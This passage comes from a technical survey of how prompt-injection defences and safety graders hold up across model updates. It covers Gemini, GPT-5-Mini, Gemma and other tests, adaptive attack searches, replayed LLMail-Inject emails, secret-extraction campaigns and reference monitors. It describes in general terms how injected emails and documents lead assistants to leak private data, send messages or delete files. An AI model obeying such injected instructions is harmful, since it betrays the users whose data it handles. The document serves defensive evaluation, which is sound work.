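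Neither study tested safety grading, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to it. The problem itself does, because a safety grader also applies a standard that can change between versions. Suppose version A of an assistant gives a harmful response to 10% of attacks and version B to 12%. The old grader recognises 95% of harmful responses, the new one recognises 75%, and neither labels a harmless response as harmful. The measured attack success rates are then:

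| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from version A | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Responses from version B | 11.4% | 9.0% |

An operator who updates the assistant and the grader together sees the rate fall from 9.5% to 9.0%, although the assistant has become more vulnerable. With either grader held fixed, the rate rises by a fifth. To compare the versions fairly, the operator can save version A's responses and score them with the new grader as well, which gives 7.5% for version A against 9.0% for version B.

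Some outcomes do not need a model grader. For the email assistant, an ordinary program can count the forwarded messages in the log.

### Comparing more than two versions

When a tester compares only two versions, the apparent trend depends on which two they pick. Gemma became more vulnerable between generations 1 and 3 but less vulnerable between generations 1 and 4. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, found that ChatGPT's F1 score on an emotion recognition test rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September. Comparing only June and September would have shown almost no change.

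Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared three successive releases from each of seven model families. They collected 100 programs for each of 119 tasks from 32 models, and ran every program to check whether it worked and whether it withstood an attack. In every family, the newest release wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first release.

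Progress across releases was uneven. One measure is the share of tasks for which 50 attempts produce a working program but no secure one. For Qwen, this share rose by 7.4 points from the first release to the middle one, then fell to slightly below its starting level. The Z.ai and Moonshot families also got worse at the middle release before recovering.

Even the newest models had some regressions that the averages did not show. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code with integer overflow, an error in which a number exceeds the space reserved for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of that error among the newest models, although it wrote more secure code overall.

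### Repeated runs

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even without an update. Chen and colleagues measured this by running the survey questions twice on each version of GPT-3.5. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference.

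Single runs can produce many false flips. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 1,000 cases, and the tester runs the set twice on the same version. On average, 90 cases will pass the first time and fail the second (0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000), and another 90 will fail first and then pass. If the tester instead runs each case five times in each round and records the majority result, the expected number of false flips from pass to fail drops to about eight.

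A majority result is a poor measure of security because it counts an attack that works one time in ten as a failure, even though an attacker can send it again. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The operator should therefore record how often each attack succeeds on each version. Measuring rare successes takes many runs. If an attack fails in all of 10 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If it fails in all of 100 runs, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

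Some of the 2.3% of grades that flipped between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash could be random variation. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times and found that overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. But positive and negative flips cancel out in the overall figure, so this does not show how many individual grades changed between runs.

The number of cases also limits what a comparison can detect. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a difference at least as large as that between the 40 negative and 70 positive flips in the example would occur less than 1% of the time. With a tenth as many cases, and four negative and seven positive flips, the figure would be about 55%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises several earlier studies of changing models, including those by Chen and colleagues and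 the *ChatLog* team, for not stating the smallest change they could have detected.

### Separating weights from serving software

Observed differences between two hosted models can come from the weights or the serving software. Sunkavalli accessed all 12 graders through one hosted platform and therefore attributes the score shifts to the weights and serving software together.

Open-weight models make it easier to separate the effects of a model change from those of a change in the provider's service. Mitra ran all four Gemma generations with the same version of the serving software, on the same type of hardware and at temperature zero, so changes in a provider's service cannot explain the differences. A tester can measure the effect of the serving software by running one set of weights on two serving systems.

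An operator using a hosted model cannot hold the serving software fixed but can estimate its effect on results, for example by running the same test on a pinned snapshot at intervals. Because the weights stay the same, any change beyond normal random variation must come from the service. Sunkavalli did this with 12 fixed essays, which every available grader scored at the start, middle and end of data collection.

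The operator can also alternate between the old and new versions during the same hours, rather than testing them a month apart. A change in the shared service is then likely to affect both sets of results. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the weights, because the provider may use different classifiers or settings for each version. For the email assistant, it still measures the change that users and attackers would encounter, since both deal with the complete service.

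## Whether a defence tuned on one model works on the next

A model update can change how much a defence helps. On a given version, the benefit of a warning is the attack success rate without it minus the rate with it. An operator who measures only the rate with the warning cannot tell whether the warning still helps, because a more robust model would have a low rate even without it.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini before and after further training on the instruction hierarchy. The two versions differ only in that training, so the comparison is close to a controlled test of a model update.

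### Training on conflicting instructions

The rule that the training teaches goes through the roles in order of rank, from system to tool. It starts with every possible response and removes those that each role's instructions exclude. If an instruction would leave no acceptable response, the model should ignore it:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and otherwise Bᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the i-th role's instructions, and Bᵢ contains those still acceptable after that role. If the email assistant's system prompt forbids forwarding, no response can satisfy both the ban and an email that asks for forwarding, so the model should ignore the email. But the rule lets an email narrow the response in any way that no higher-ranking role has excluded. That gives emails more authority than OpenAI's Model Spec does, so an operator who relies on this rule must state the ban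 explicitly.

Each training task consists of a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the response. A language model drafted the tasks, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The developers kept only the tasks whose graders distinguished the passing samples from the failing ones, then reviewed them by hand. They avoided using models as graders because models make mistakes. Guo and colleagues give two examples in which a model grader judged the attack successful although the response had obeyed the system message.

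The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so a failure usually means that the model followed the wrong instruction. Some tasks contain one rule, others combine two to six, and others ask the model to extract something from a message in a strict format. The rest are harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without these requests, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the average score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

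During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the empty slot. It proposes a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, receives the grade and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the training reinforces the answers that pass. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it revises them against a model that keeps improving.

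### Gains on attacks outside the training set

Robustness here is the share of prompts for which the response obeys the highest-ranking instruction. Averaged over 16 tests, it rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also rose on three kinds of attack that the training had not used: fake system messages, messages from a separately trained attacking model, and a fixed collection written by people. The gains on other tests were uneven:

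| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Prompt injection and conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Developer against user, TensorTrust | 76% | 91% |
| System against user, long conversations | 84% | 95% |
| System against developer, long conversations | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests answered, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
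| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The internal injection test is the most relevant to the email assistant because some of its attacks try to make an agent send malicious emails. But its attacks are fixed, and a score of 100% only shows that the test has become too easy for this model.

### Reminders that stopped helping

Guo and colleagues then added five common defences to each version. Two change the prompt. One repeats the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking message (a "sandwich" defence), and the other explains the hierarchy in the system prompt. The remaining three use a second copy of the model to score each response, rewrite it, or pick the best of four.

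Most of these defences helped GPT-5-Mini. The sandwich and the rewriting step, for example, made it more robust with only a slight loss of capability. On the trained version, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of capability, and some defences made both worse. An operator who kept a reminder through this update could therefore have got worse answers and no extra protection.

The trained version had less room to improve, since its average robustness of 94.1% leaves 5.9 points to gain, compared with 15.9 before training. This explains why a defence would help less, but not why it would do harm.

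The result comes from one pair of models. It also relies on averages over many tests, so a defence that looks useless overall might still stop one type of attack. Most of the attacks were fixed in advance. The output monitor, which scores each response, added little against these, but it slowed down a model that Guo and colleagues trained to attack the new version.

### Paid human testers

For a harder test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from high school diplomas to PhDs. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task, revising their messages as they went. The prize for each combination was $30 per worker assigned to it, usually $510 in total, and was shared among those who succeeded. Workers earned more when fewer others succeeded, which encouraged effort on hard tasks and discouraged them from sharing their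 methods.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| Trained version | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| Trained version with output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The training clearly made the model harder to attack, since the workers succeeded less often even though they tried more. The evidence for the monitor is weaker. Successes fell from about 31 to 19 with the monitor, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the monitor had no effect. The test also counted an attack as failed whenever the monitor flagged the response, so it did not measure how many acceptable responses the monitor would block.

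### One detection prompt on four models

Operators who cannot train the main model can still tune a prompt, but *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an automatically tuned prompt can closely fit one model. The study used GPT-4.1-mini to detect essays containing text meant to influence an automatic grader. Its method alternates between improving the attacks and improving the detection prompt. A language model receives a description of the current prompt's errors, suggests corrections and rewrites the prompt.

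Liu and colleagues tuned on 50 generated essays and tested on real ones from a course at National Taiwan University, 143 with injections and 100 without. After eight rounds, they also ran the tuned prompt on three other models without changing a word:

| Model | Recall, starting prompt | Recall, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |
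| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |

Liu and colleagues describe this as strong transferability, and the tuned prompt did beat the starting prompt on every model. But an operator who switched from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would miss 61% of attacks instead of 16%. The 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash is also largely due to the model itself, which caught 62% with the untuned prompt.

Tuning on each model separately helps to explain the two low scores. Four rounds of tuning on Flash-Lite gave a recall of 89%, compared with 21% for the four-round prompt from GPT-4.1-mini, so Flash-Lite could do the task but needed a different prompt. On GPT-4.1-nano, separate tuning reached only 34%, so the low score there was probably due mostly to the model's limited ability. Comparing recall alone slightly overstates the benefit of separate tuning, because Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless essays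 with its own prompt and none with the transferred one.

The false-alarm rate did not transfer reliably between models either. After two rounds of tuning, the prompt flagged 12% of harmless essays on GPT-4.1-mini and 49% on a Gemini Flash model. After eight rounds, the rates were 11% and 8%. The paper labels the Gemini model 2.0 in these results and 2.5 in the recall results.

These models are alternatives to one another, and the test covers only essay grading. It shows how much results can vary between models given the same prompt, but not how much a typical version update would change them.

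### The same defences on five agents

Some defences do help on a range of models. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested five defences on agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task by running commands. The attacks were prompt injections in files and other material that the agents read. The average attack success rates over five models were:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
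|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit warnings against injected instructions | 14.3% |
| Labels marking the source and limits of each text | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the text before the model reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, an external detector | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, an external detector | 44.0% |

Labels reduced attack success on all five models, but paraphrasing raised attack success by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-14B. The effect on ordinary work varied even more. Explicit warnings increased the share of tasks completed by 42.4 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but reduced it by 16.9 points on Gemma 3 12B. An explicit warning is therefore worth trying on most models, but an operator cannot predict from one model's results how it will affect task completion on another.

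The 58.2% baseline is high because Nguyen and colleagues chose tasks on which the agents were especially vulnerable. Across the full benchmark, the average without defences was 19.6%, and newer models were not consistently more robust, as was also true of the four Gemma generations. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, tended to miss successful attacks that human reviewers caught.

Changing the agent's software can matter as much as changing its model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents with the model unchanged, 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the attacks might also have failed on a second try in the original software, so the drop probably overstates the effect of changing the software.

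### Predicting transfer from similar behaviour

If defences fit particular models, they might transfer best between models that behave alike. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested this idea on 82 models. They sent every model the same prompts and converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two models is then

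D = √( (1/m) × Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖² )

where m is the number of prompts, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the two models' average response vectors for prompt j. Models that answer alike have a small distance.

The defence was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before each prompt. For each of 23 source models, Helm and colleagues tried 220 examples and kept the one that stopped the most attacks. They then used these examples on other models. The benefit fell as the distance between the source and target models grew.

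Across 51 target models, taking the example from the nearest source reduced attack success by 3.8 points more than taking it from a random source, as measured by a grader that looks for refusal phrases. The advantage was 1.4 points with a model grader. Compared with a random source from the target's own provider, the nearest source did better on 14 of 30 targets, worse on eight and the same on eight. Those counts alone could easily be due to chance, but under the phrase-matching grader the median win was 8.7 points and the median loss was 0.8.

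In a second experiment, the 100 systems were all Gemma 3 4B with different system prompts. Transferred examples beat randomly chosen examples on 91% of targets. Choosing the nearest source instead of a random one added only one point, partly because almost half of the source systems had selected the same example.

The defence reduced the share of harmless prompts that the source models answered from 73% to 41%, according to the phrase-matching grader. On new attacks, harmful answers fell by about as much as harmless ones did. Much of what transferred may therefore have been a general tendency to refuse, which would make an email assistant useless. The study also covered only requests for harmful content and one type of defence, so its results may not apply to warnings against injection.

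Behavioural distance is more useful for deciding what to test first. Using ten prompts and saved results from other models, Helm and colleagues identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 84%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. An operator could run a similar check on release day to decide which old defences to try first on the new version.

### Why transfer fails

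An operator who writes a warning by trial and error corrects the mistakes of the model they try it on. *AEGIS* does this systematically, since each revision starts from the current model's errors. Another model may make different mistakes. Suppose the email assistant's operator tests 100 attack emails, some phrased as polite requests and others formatted like tool output, and writes a warning that stops all the polite requests but has no effect on the rest:

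| Attacks that succeed | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Polite requests, no warning | 25 | 3 |
| Imitation tool output, no warning | 5 | 17 |
| All attacks, no warning | 30 | 20 |
| All attacks, with the warning | 5 | 17 |

Without the warning, version B is more robust to attacks than version A. But the warning lowers the attack success rate by only three percentage points on version B, compared with 25 on version A, so the attack success rate of an assistant that uses the warning more than triples after the update from A to B.

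A defence can also depend on cues that one model weighs heavily, such as the position of a reminder or the tone of an attack. In a file-deletion test in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), GPT-5.5 never carried out requests containing emphatic claims of authority, but carried out a plain request with no such claim in 84% of trials. An operator who tested only emphatic attacks would have recorded complete protection. Even the protection against emphatic attacks could disappear if the next model gives less weight to tone.

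A defence may also duplicate what the next model has learned in training, which would explain why the reminders in *IH-Challenge* stopped helping. Guo and colleagues do not establish why some defences did harm, but simple arithmetic shows one way it can happen. Suppose a rewriting step corrects a share f of the wrong responses and spoils a share s of the right ones. If the model is right with probability p, the step changes its robustness by

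f × (1 − p) − s × p

If the rewriter corrects 40% of wrong answers (f) and spoils 3% of right ones (s), it raises accuracy by 3.8 points for a model that is right 84.1% of the time and lowers it by about half a point for one that is right 94.1% of the time. The rewriter is equally good in both cases, but the better model gives it fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

These causes call for different responses. The operator can drop a redundant warning and retune one that was fitted to the old model's mistakes, but if the new model is too weak for the task, there may be no wording that works. Running the new model with and without the warning shows whether the warning is redundant, and briefly trying to retune it helps to tell the other two cases apart.

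### Checks outside the model

A check in ordinary software applies the same rule whichever model is installed. The output monitor in *IH-Challenge* is instead a copy of the model it checks, so an update could change its judgement too.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models from different families, each with three secrets to protect, and every model leaked all three. Combining defences that relied on the model limited the worst leak in 5,000 attacks to a severity of 0.10, where 0.90 means that one response revealed every secret. Each of those defences alone allowed a leak of 0.9 or more. The study found that fixed programs that filter the output were far more reliable than any model's own resistance, but such a filter still has the same gaps as a blocklist for incoming text.

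Leong tested a stricter arrangement, in which a program called a reference monitor checks both what enters the model and what the model tries to do. The findings need care, because the revision of October 20, 2026 withdraws or narrows many claims in the first version:

- The first version's keyword score is not evidence that models recognised forged claims of authority.
- Leong no longer relies on an earlier comparison in which the best prompt defence for one model barely helped another, because its logs are missing.
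- No vendor received notice before publication, and the code and data are not public, although the first version stated otherwise.
- Of 473 attacks in an additional test of the monitor, only 33 actually exercised it.

The revision still supports the claim that prompt defences are model-specific. A later test found defences that cut GPT-4.1-mini's deletion rate from 100% to 1% and three other models' rates to zero, so a good prompt can work well on a given model. Leong concludes that operators need to validate prompt defences on each model.

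The monitor requires every stored record to carry a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. Each deletion also needs a permission token that covers only one folder. The surrounding software issues the token without showing it to the model, and the monitor compares the token with the file path in the model's request. Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records before any model saw them. In the other 600 trials, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder and never succeeded.

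Leong describes this as a test that the program works correctly. It does not estimate how well the program would resist attackers who adapt. A simpler check that compared only the text of the file path would have allowed 34 of the 83 attempts.

The monitor could not check whether anyone wanted a permitted deletion. When a correctly signed record contained an attacker's instruction to delete files inside the permitted folder, the deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials, because the record was authentic and the token was valid. A rerun with a higher limit on the models' response length raised the number to 36, because the original limit had cut off some of Claude's requests.

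An update can therefore still affect a product with external checks. A new version may attempt more of the harmful actions that the rules permit, or call tools that the rules do not cover. In Leong's trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro made three calls to a code-execution tool that was not on the monitor's list of restricted tools. The test environment did not execute them, but a real product might have. Refusing every tool that is not explicitly allowed would block such calls.

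The email assistant's list of approved recipients would work the same way after an update, but the operator would have to retest whether version B sends private messages to approved colleagues at a stranger's request.

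## Tests in which the tester adapts to the defence

After an update, an operator can rerun a replay set of earlier attacks or test adaptively, revising each attempt based on the current system's responses, as a real attacker can. A replay set usually makes the new version look more robust than it is, as Mitra's Gemma tests showed, because those attacks target the weaknesses of older systems and may miss new ones.

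### How many old attacks still work

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses records from LLMail-Inject, a public competition, to calculate how often attacks carry over between models. Teams wrote emails intended to make an assistant send a message its user had not requested. Some teams submitted the same email to two models with the same defence. In 285 of these cases, the email succeeded on at least one model, and in 22 of those (7.7%) it succeeded on both. An email that succeeded on one model therefore had a 14.3% chance of succeeding on the other (44 of 307, because each of the 22 cases counts in both directions).

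The rate ranged from 4.5% to 38.9% depending on the defence. The teams chose which emails to resubmit, so the rates may not hold for attacks in general.

Russinovich then replayed the competition's successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b, a model that no team had targeted. Only 128 of 2,052 attempts succeeded (6.2%), partly because the competition's prompts contained two warnings against injected instructions. Removing both warnings raised the success rate from 7.0% to 25.4% on a sample of 256 attacks. An operator who removed them because the replay rate was low would have made the new model much less secure.

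Russinovich also tested a new defence, CounterSteer, which alters the model's internal activity wherever it reads tool results. None of the 2,052 replayed attacks succeeded against it. AutoDojo, a program that rewrites attacks after seeing how the defended agent responds, still succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% without the defence. AutoDojo's starting texts accounted for most of these successes, and rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points. The replayed attacks had therefore missed some weaknesses that a different fixed set would have revealed.

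Another search tried 24 wordings on each of 18 test cases. The attacks were meant to change a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of a message. The defence reduced the success rate per attempt from 70.8% to 30.3%, but at least one wording still worked in 13 of the 18 cases.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences. The user asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry that contained an injection, and the attack succeeded only if Gemini made a tool call that sent the attacker private data from the conversation. Three search programs generated the attacks. Each attack had to work across many invented conversations, because a real attacker would not know what the user had said.

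For the fixed test, Shi and colleagues searched for attacks on Gemini 2.0 without any defence, then tried those attacks on the model with each of eight defences. For the adaptive test, they repeated the searches with each defence in place. The table gives the success rate of the best attack from any of the three programs, in a calendar task where the private data was a passport number:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
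|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers throughout the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks the text and its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Separate model checks the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
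| Separate model checks the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Several of these defences came from research that had tested them mainly on fixed, hand-written attacks. The best result for the text markers does not reflect a larger change against one of the three search programs, where the attack success rate rose from 18.0% to 82.4%.

Adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones against two of the defences. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search program poor feedback without making the model more robust. A real attacker can use either kind of attack, so the higher of the two success rates is the better guide to the risk. Even that rate is a minimum, since a better search might find a stronger attack.

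The last defence in the table does not use the untrusted text, which may explain why rewording had little effect on it. If the user asks for a summary and the model sends an email, the mismatch is visible regardless of how the attacker phrased the instruction. But Shi and colleagues caution that this check and the warning probably suit their simple test, where an attack needs only one extra tool call. The warning also includes an instruction not to reveal private information, so it could block users who want to share their own data.

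In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had defeated twelve published defences.

### Training on the previous version's attacks

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of generated attacks, each paired with a response that did what the user had asked and ignored the injection. Shi and colleagues then replayed attacks from the searches on Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old version to 18% on the new one. New searches on Gemini 2.5 gave a very different result:

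| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching rewrites | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Rewrites guided by a second model | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Added random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training stopped almost all attacks that used random tokens, but many attacks in ordinary language still worked. The average of the six rates fell by slightly more than half, from 89.4% to 42.1%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, which is the difference in percentage points. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new version's robustness if they had used only the replayed attacks.

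A new version trained on attacks against an old one learns to resist those attacks and similar ones. Shi and colleagues warn that a small, hand-written collection may not prepare a model for unseen attacks, even in the same scenario. They therefore generated a much more varied collection, which helped with tools left out of the training. It still could not include every wording, and the new searches were specifically for wordings the trained model had not learned to resist. Shi and colleagues also think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made the attacks in ordinary language harder to reduce.

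The same three search programs produced both the training attacks and the test attacks, so the results don't show how well the training protects against attacks from a different kind of search.

The warning remained useful after the update. Adding it to Gemini 2.5 cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. By contrast, most of the defences that Guo and colleagues added to GPT-5-Mini after its hierarchy training helped little. One difference is that attacks on Gemini 2.5 still succeeded very often without the warning, which left more room for improvement.

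These results are for the Flash versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 without the extra protections in Google's products. Google has since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date.

### Choosing a defence on development attacks

A developer who compares many defences on the same attacks can overestimate the best one, even if some of the tests are adaptive. Russinovich tried at least 20 variants of CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b. One challenger beat the existing version in every development comparison, including a search that tried 48 wordings on each case. Russinovich then compared the two versions on reserved attacks, in a single run whose criteria were fixed in advance:

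| Test | Existing version | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Development, changed details (web pages) | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Development, agent tasks | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Reserved, changed details (web pages) | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| Reserved, unrequested actions (web pages) | 0% | 4.2% |
| Reserved, unrequested actions (tool logs) | 0% | 3.1% |

The challenger did worse on the reserved attacks, and Russinovich rejected it. Each reserved web-page test had only 24 cases, and the first comparison was four successful attacks to one. That is too few to prove the challenger was worse, but the results gave no reason to prefer it.

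Chance alone can produce a misleading winner. Suppose an operator compares 20 warnings that all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each on a separate random sample of 100 attacks. The probability that a given warning scores 5% or lower is 5.8%, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.058)^20 ≈ 0.70

The operator would probably choose a warning that seems to halve the risk, even though it is no better than the others. A reserved test avoids this error, as leaving out a whole dataset does, because the developer could not have tuned the defence to it. Once the operator uses the reserved attacks to choose between more variants, those attacks become development attacks too.

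### How long an adaptive test should run

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* shows how much a result can depend on the number of attempts. The study included more than 20,000 attempts to extract three secrets from a system prompt, across nine configurations, one with no defence. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round and used the responses to plan the next round. Campaigns lasted between 25 and 500 rounds.

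After 25 rounds, no defence had leaked all three secrets in one response (a severity of 0.9 or more). In longer campaigns, five defences did:

| Defence | Rounds before a severe leak | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter with patterns and a classifier | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Tags around user input | 84 | 840 |
| Instruction hierarchy stated in the prompt | 247 | 2,470 |
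| Rules repeated at the start and end | 277 | 2,770 |

These failures were hard to predict from early results. Severity typically stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. The worst severity for the repeated rules was 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 after 277.

The study concludes that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risk significantly overestimating a defence's robustness. Its results suggest that even 100 rounds can be too few, because two of the five defences would have passed a test of that length. The exact numbers are uncertain, since another campaign against the same defence could succeed after fewer or more rounds.

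The study also tested a filter that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Nothing leaked in six runs of 500 rounds, whether the filter was used alone or combined with other defences. The study gives the total as 15,000 attempts, but six runs of 5,000 attempts would make 30,000.

This perfect score applies only to exact copies. The filter blocks exact text from the system prompt, and the scoring program counts a leak only when it finds such text or the assistant's name. A paraphrased or encoded secret could therefore pass the filter without counting as a leak. The study acknowledges this limitation. It also did not test attacks spread over several messages. Some of the study's authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and which the paper recommends.

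An exact filter suits a password or an access code that the operator knows in advance. It is much less useful for the email assistant, which must keep a whole mailbox private while still quoting from it in legitimate summaries.

### A common platform for adaptive tests

Adaptive tests are hard to compare when each research team uses its own tasks and software. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, address this with a platform of four interchangeable modules:

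- The benchmark module supplies a user's task, the material that the model reads and a task for the attacker to inject.
- The attack module writes the injection and places it in the material.
- The defence module processes the input and returns the protected model's response.
- The evaluator measures attack success and how well the model did the user's task.

According to Geng and colleagues, the eight earlier benchmarks they compared all used fixed attacks. PIArena adds an adaptive attack in which a small language model rewrites failed injections based on whether the defence blocked them or the target model ignored them. The attack needs only the system's responses, so it also works on hosted models whose weights are secret.

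The injected tasks are more realistic than the fixed phrases in many older tests. They include phishing links, advertisements, false claims that a subscription has expired and fake system errors. Geng and colleagues found that defences that worked well on some tasks often failed on others, and that their adaptive attack bypassed many defences. Attacks still succeeded at high rates against GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

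Defences had particular difficulty when the injected task resembled the user's task. If a user asks an email assistant when a meeting starts and a malicious email gives the wrong time, the assistant may repeat that time. The email contains a false statement but no instruction, so there is nothing in it for a defence that detects instructions to flag.

The main benefit of such a platform for an operator is being able to rerun the attack after a model update. The operator can keep the tasks, defence and search budget fixed and compare new searches on the old and new versions, instead of replaying the old version's attacks on the new one.

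### What zero failures can show

Suppose the email assistant resists all 300 attacks in a test. If each attack independently has a probability p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^300. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The true success rate could therefore still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 100,000 attack messages of the same kind arrive later, up to about 1,000 could succeed. A convenient approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials:

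| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the true rate | Possible failures in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The trials must also be independent. In one of Russinovich's tests, an automated search failed in all 48 runs against a defended Qwen model, but these were three runs on each of 16 cases. Treating the runs as independent would give an upper limit of about 7% on the search's success rate (by a slightly stricter formula than the one above). Russinovich counts only the 16 cases and gives a limit of about 21%.

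An adapting attacker breaks a more basic assumption, that later attacks resemble a random sample of the tested ones. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible wordings works every time. A test of 300 random wordings then has a 74% chance of finding no failures, and the 1% limit on the failure rate is correct for random wordings. An attacker who tries wordings at random needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find one that works, and fewer if the responses help guide the search. The attacker can then send that wording in the next 100,000 messages, nearly all of which could succeed.

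Google's tests show that a single wording can work across many conversations. The strongest calendar attack on Gemini 2.5, found by a search that used 2,160 queries, succeeded in 94.6% of conversations that the search had not used. Creating a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

A larger replay set narrows the statistical limit, but even after 30,000 replayed attacks without a failure, the operator does not know how many attempts a new search would need to find one. An adaptive test measures this directly, but only for the search method and number of attempts used. If a search finds nothing in 3,000 attempts, a different method or a longer search may still succeed.

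## Changes and failures observed in deployed systems

A test of a hosted system measures its behaviour that day, but the provider can change the system the next day. The 2023 comparison of GPT-4's behaviour in March and June used two snapshots with different names. Later studies looked for changes in models whose names had stayed the same.

### Tracking token probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider, so an open-weight model served by two providers counts as two. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

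Their method uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20 of these along with the text. Training a model further or reducing its numerical precision usually alters all of its weights, which shifts the probabilities slightly even for an unrelated prompt. The prompt can therefore be as short as the letter "x", and one token of output is enough.

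The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because the provider processes each request together with other users' requests and may send it to different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages:

1. Send "x" every hour and record the log probabilities of the likeliest first tokens.
2. Average each token's log probability over 24 responses, and again over the next 24.
3. Calculate the average difference over all n tokens, S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i.
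4. Flag a change if S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

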